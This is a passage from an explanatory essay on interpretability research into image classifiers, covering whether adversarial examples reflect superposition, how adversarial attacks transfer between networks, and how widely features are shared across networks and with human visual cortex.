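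Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues suggested that the second network may pick up the first one's associations. For example, if a moderately accurate network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network trained on such labels will learn the same association. People would think the labels were wrong, but they could easily describe the association behind them. So successful training on wrong labels does not by itself show that the network has learned features people cannot describe.

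Superposition offers another way in which nameable features could produce changes that look like noise. *Toy Models of Superposition (2022)* reported that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed in more features per dimension, but was hesitant about how much this explains in practice. If a layer's activations *h* are a sum of feature directions $v_i$ of length 1, each multiplied by its activation $a_i$, then reading off feature *j* gives

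$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from other features. It is normally small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, to the reading for "cat". A person would see no cat in the result, only faint traces of 50 unrelated things.

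Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this more thoroughly. In small networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in ResNet18, a full image network, so they relied on indirect signs. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately in versions trained to resist attacks, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage, a strong attack increased the average number of active dictionary features from 126 to 351, as one would expect if it worked by slightly activating many features.

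They also suggest that Ilyas and colleagues' new networks learned from interfering combinations of useful circuits. If so, the networks share an arrangement of features, many of which people might recognize individually, rather than additional features that people have no names for. The idea is attractive, but their own experiments did not test it by training networks on relabelled images.

The arrangement would also have to be similar in separately trained networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that correlations in the training data can make it similar. When small networks were trained on independent inputs, each seed produced a different arrangement of features, and only 5% of adversarial attacks transferred between networks. When strong correlations in the inputs led every network to nearly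 the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a car also pushed the network away from "horse" and towards "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Superposition therefore explains these attacks well when compression is severe and rather poorly otherwise. The researchers say that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only possible cause.

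### What remains of the 2019 claim

Goh and Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently replicated the experimental result, and Crawford and colleagues have since reproduced it. Ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict their class but that people overlook, and separately trained classifiers respond to some of the same patterns.

These patterns may not be features in the sense that interpretability researchers use. Ilyas and colleagues call any function of an image a feature, whereas an interpretability researcher would look for a neuron or a direction that represents it, and the relabelling experiment does not identify one. The experiment shows that classifiers share more than the features people recognize, but an accuracy of 43.7% could come from ten such patterns or from thousands.

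### Universal dimensions of visual representation

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, measured sharing across whole networks without naming anything. They divided each layer's activity into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Then they tried to predict each component from another network's activations, using a weighted sum of activations from all the layers they sampled. A component's universality is the median accuracy over the other networks in its group:

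$$U_d = \operatorname{median}(r_{d,1},\, r_{d,2},\, \ldots,\, r_{d,m}),$$

where $r_{d,k}$ is the correlation between the real values of component *d* and those predicted from network *k*, on photographs that the researchers did not use to fit the prediction. A score near 1 means that almost every other network contains the same information in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

They also tried to predict each component from the brain activity of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs in a scanner. The last two columns below show how closely a component's universality tracked its similarity to the brain, before and after allowing for its rank:

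| Networks | What varied | Components | Correlation with brain similarity | After allowing for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s | Seed | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 ImageNet classifiers | Architecture | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50s | Training task | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | Seed | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most components in the trained networks had universality scores near zero, even when only the seed varied. A small group scored close to 1, and these were by far the most similar to brain activity. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components, a standard measure of its resemblance to the visual cortex hardly fell and on average rose slightly. Untrained networks, an important control, also had shared components, which must come from the images and the networks' design, but these matched the brain much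 less well. The untrained networks still have the highest correlation in the table between universality and brain similarity, at 0.84, because correlation measures whether the two scores rise together, not how high they get.

Chen and Bonner set no cutoff for a shared component, so they give no count or percentage. Any percentage would be hard to interpret, since most principal components account for very little of a network's activity. A component can also mix shared and private information. If 30% of its variance comes from something another network represents and the rest is unpredictable, the correlation cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55. Chen and Bonner acknowledge that dividing up the activity differently might reveal more universality.

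Work on brains gives some reason to expect that neural networks share features people do not recognize. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex (2024)* reports that people share visual dimensions far beyond the few with the most variance, and that methods focusing on those few have missed most of the information about what a person is seeing. Whether networks share as many low-variance dimensions is an open question.

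### Whether the shared dimensions were legible

Chen and Bonner inspected the 100 most universal components from the last layer before the output in the nine ResNet-50s. They made a map that placed photographs close together if these components responded to them similarly. The photographs formed recognizable groups, such as people, sports, animals and food. A map made from the 100 least universal components had no clear groups. How similar two photographs were according to the most universal components also correlated with how similar their captions were, at 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the least universal components.

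So the shared components were interpretable as a set, but nobody named them individually. The 100 may also include many near-copies, since Chen and Bonner pooled all nine networks and a highly universal component should appear in each. Captions are a poor way to detect what people cannot put into words, so a component could recur in every network and still contribute nothing to the 0.37.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* has better evidence on this point, because people inspected the dimensions individually. The researchers described each of 162 image models with 50 dimensions, then showed raters the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. Raters found no common object, concept or appearance in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. This is the clearest sign so far that features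 people do not recognize tend to differ from network to network. The model-specific dimensions still mattered, since removing one damaged the description of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one.

This appears to conflict with the work on adversarial examples, which found shared patterns that people do not see, but both results can be right if the prominent unnamed features are mostly specific to one model and some of the faint ones are shared. With only 50 dimensions per model, researchers capture the largest differences between photographs, and a faint pattern that barely changes the activations would not get a dimension of its own. An attacker, however, looks for small changes that have a large effect on the answer. The researchers also note that their method cannot recover features in superposition, and that they tested photographs of everyday objects on models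 built for tasks that people find useful. All of this favours dimensions that people can recognize.

### Agreement on ordinary photographs

A fur detector in one network may be easy to predict from a dog detector in another, so a high universality score does not identify the feature that the two networks share. To tell the detectors apart, researchers would need photographs of fur without dogs, such as pictures of cats. The score also depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that in a set of networks trained to count red pixels, the count would be universal but have little to do with vision in general.

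The score also doesn't show whether the networks compute the feature in the same way. Li and colleagues found that networks trained by different methods all learn representations that work well for classifying ordinary photographs, but an alteration that fools one network often has little effect on another, which suggests that this is a practical concern. A much harder test of whether Chen and Bonner's networks share more than their outputs would be to show them the same altered photographs and check whether their most universal components still agree.
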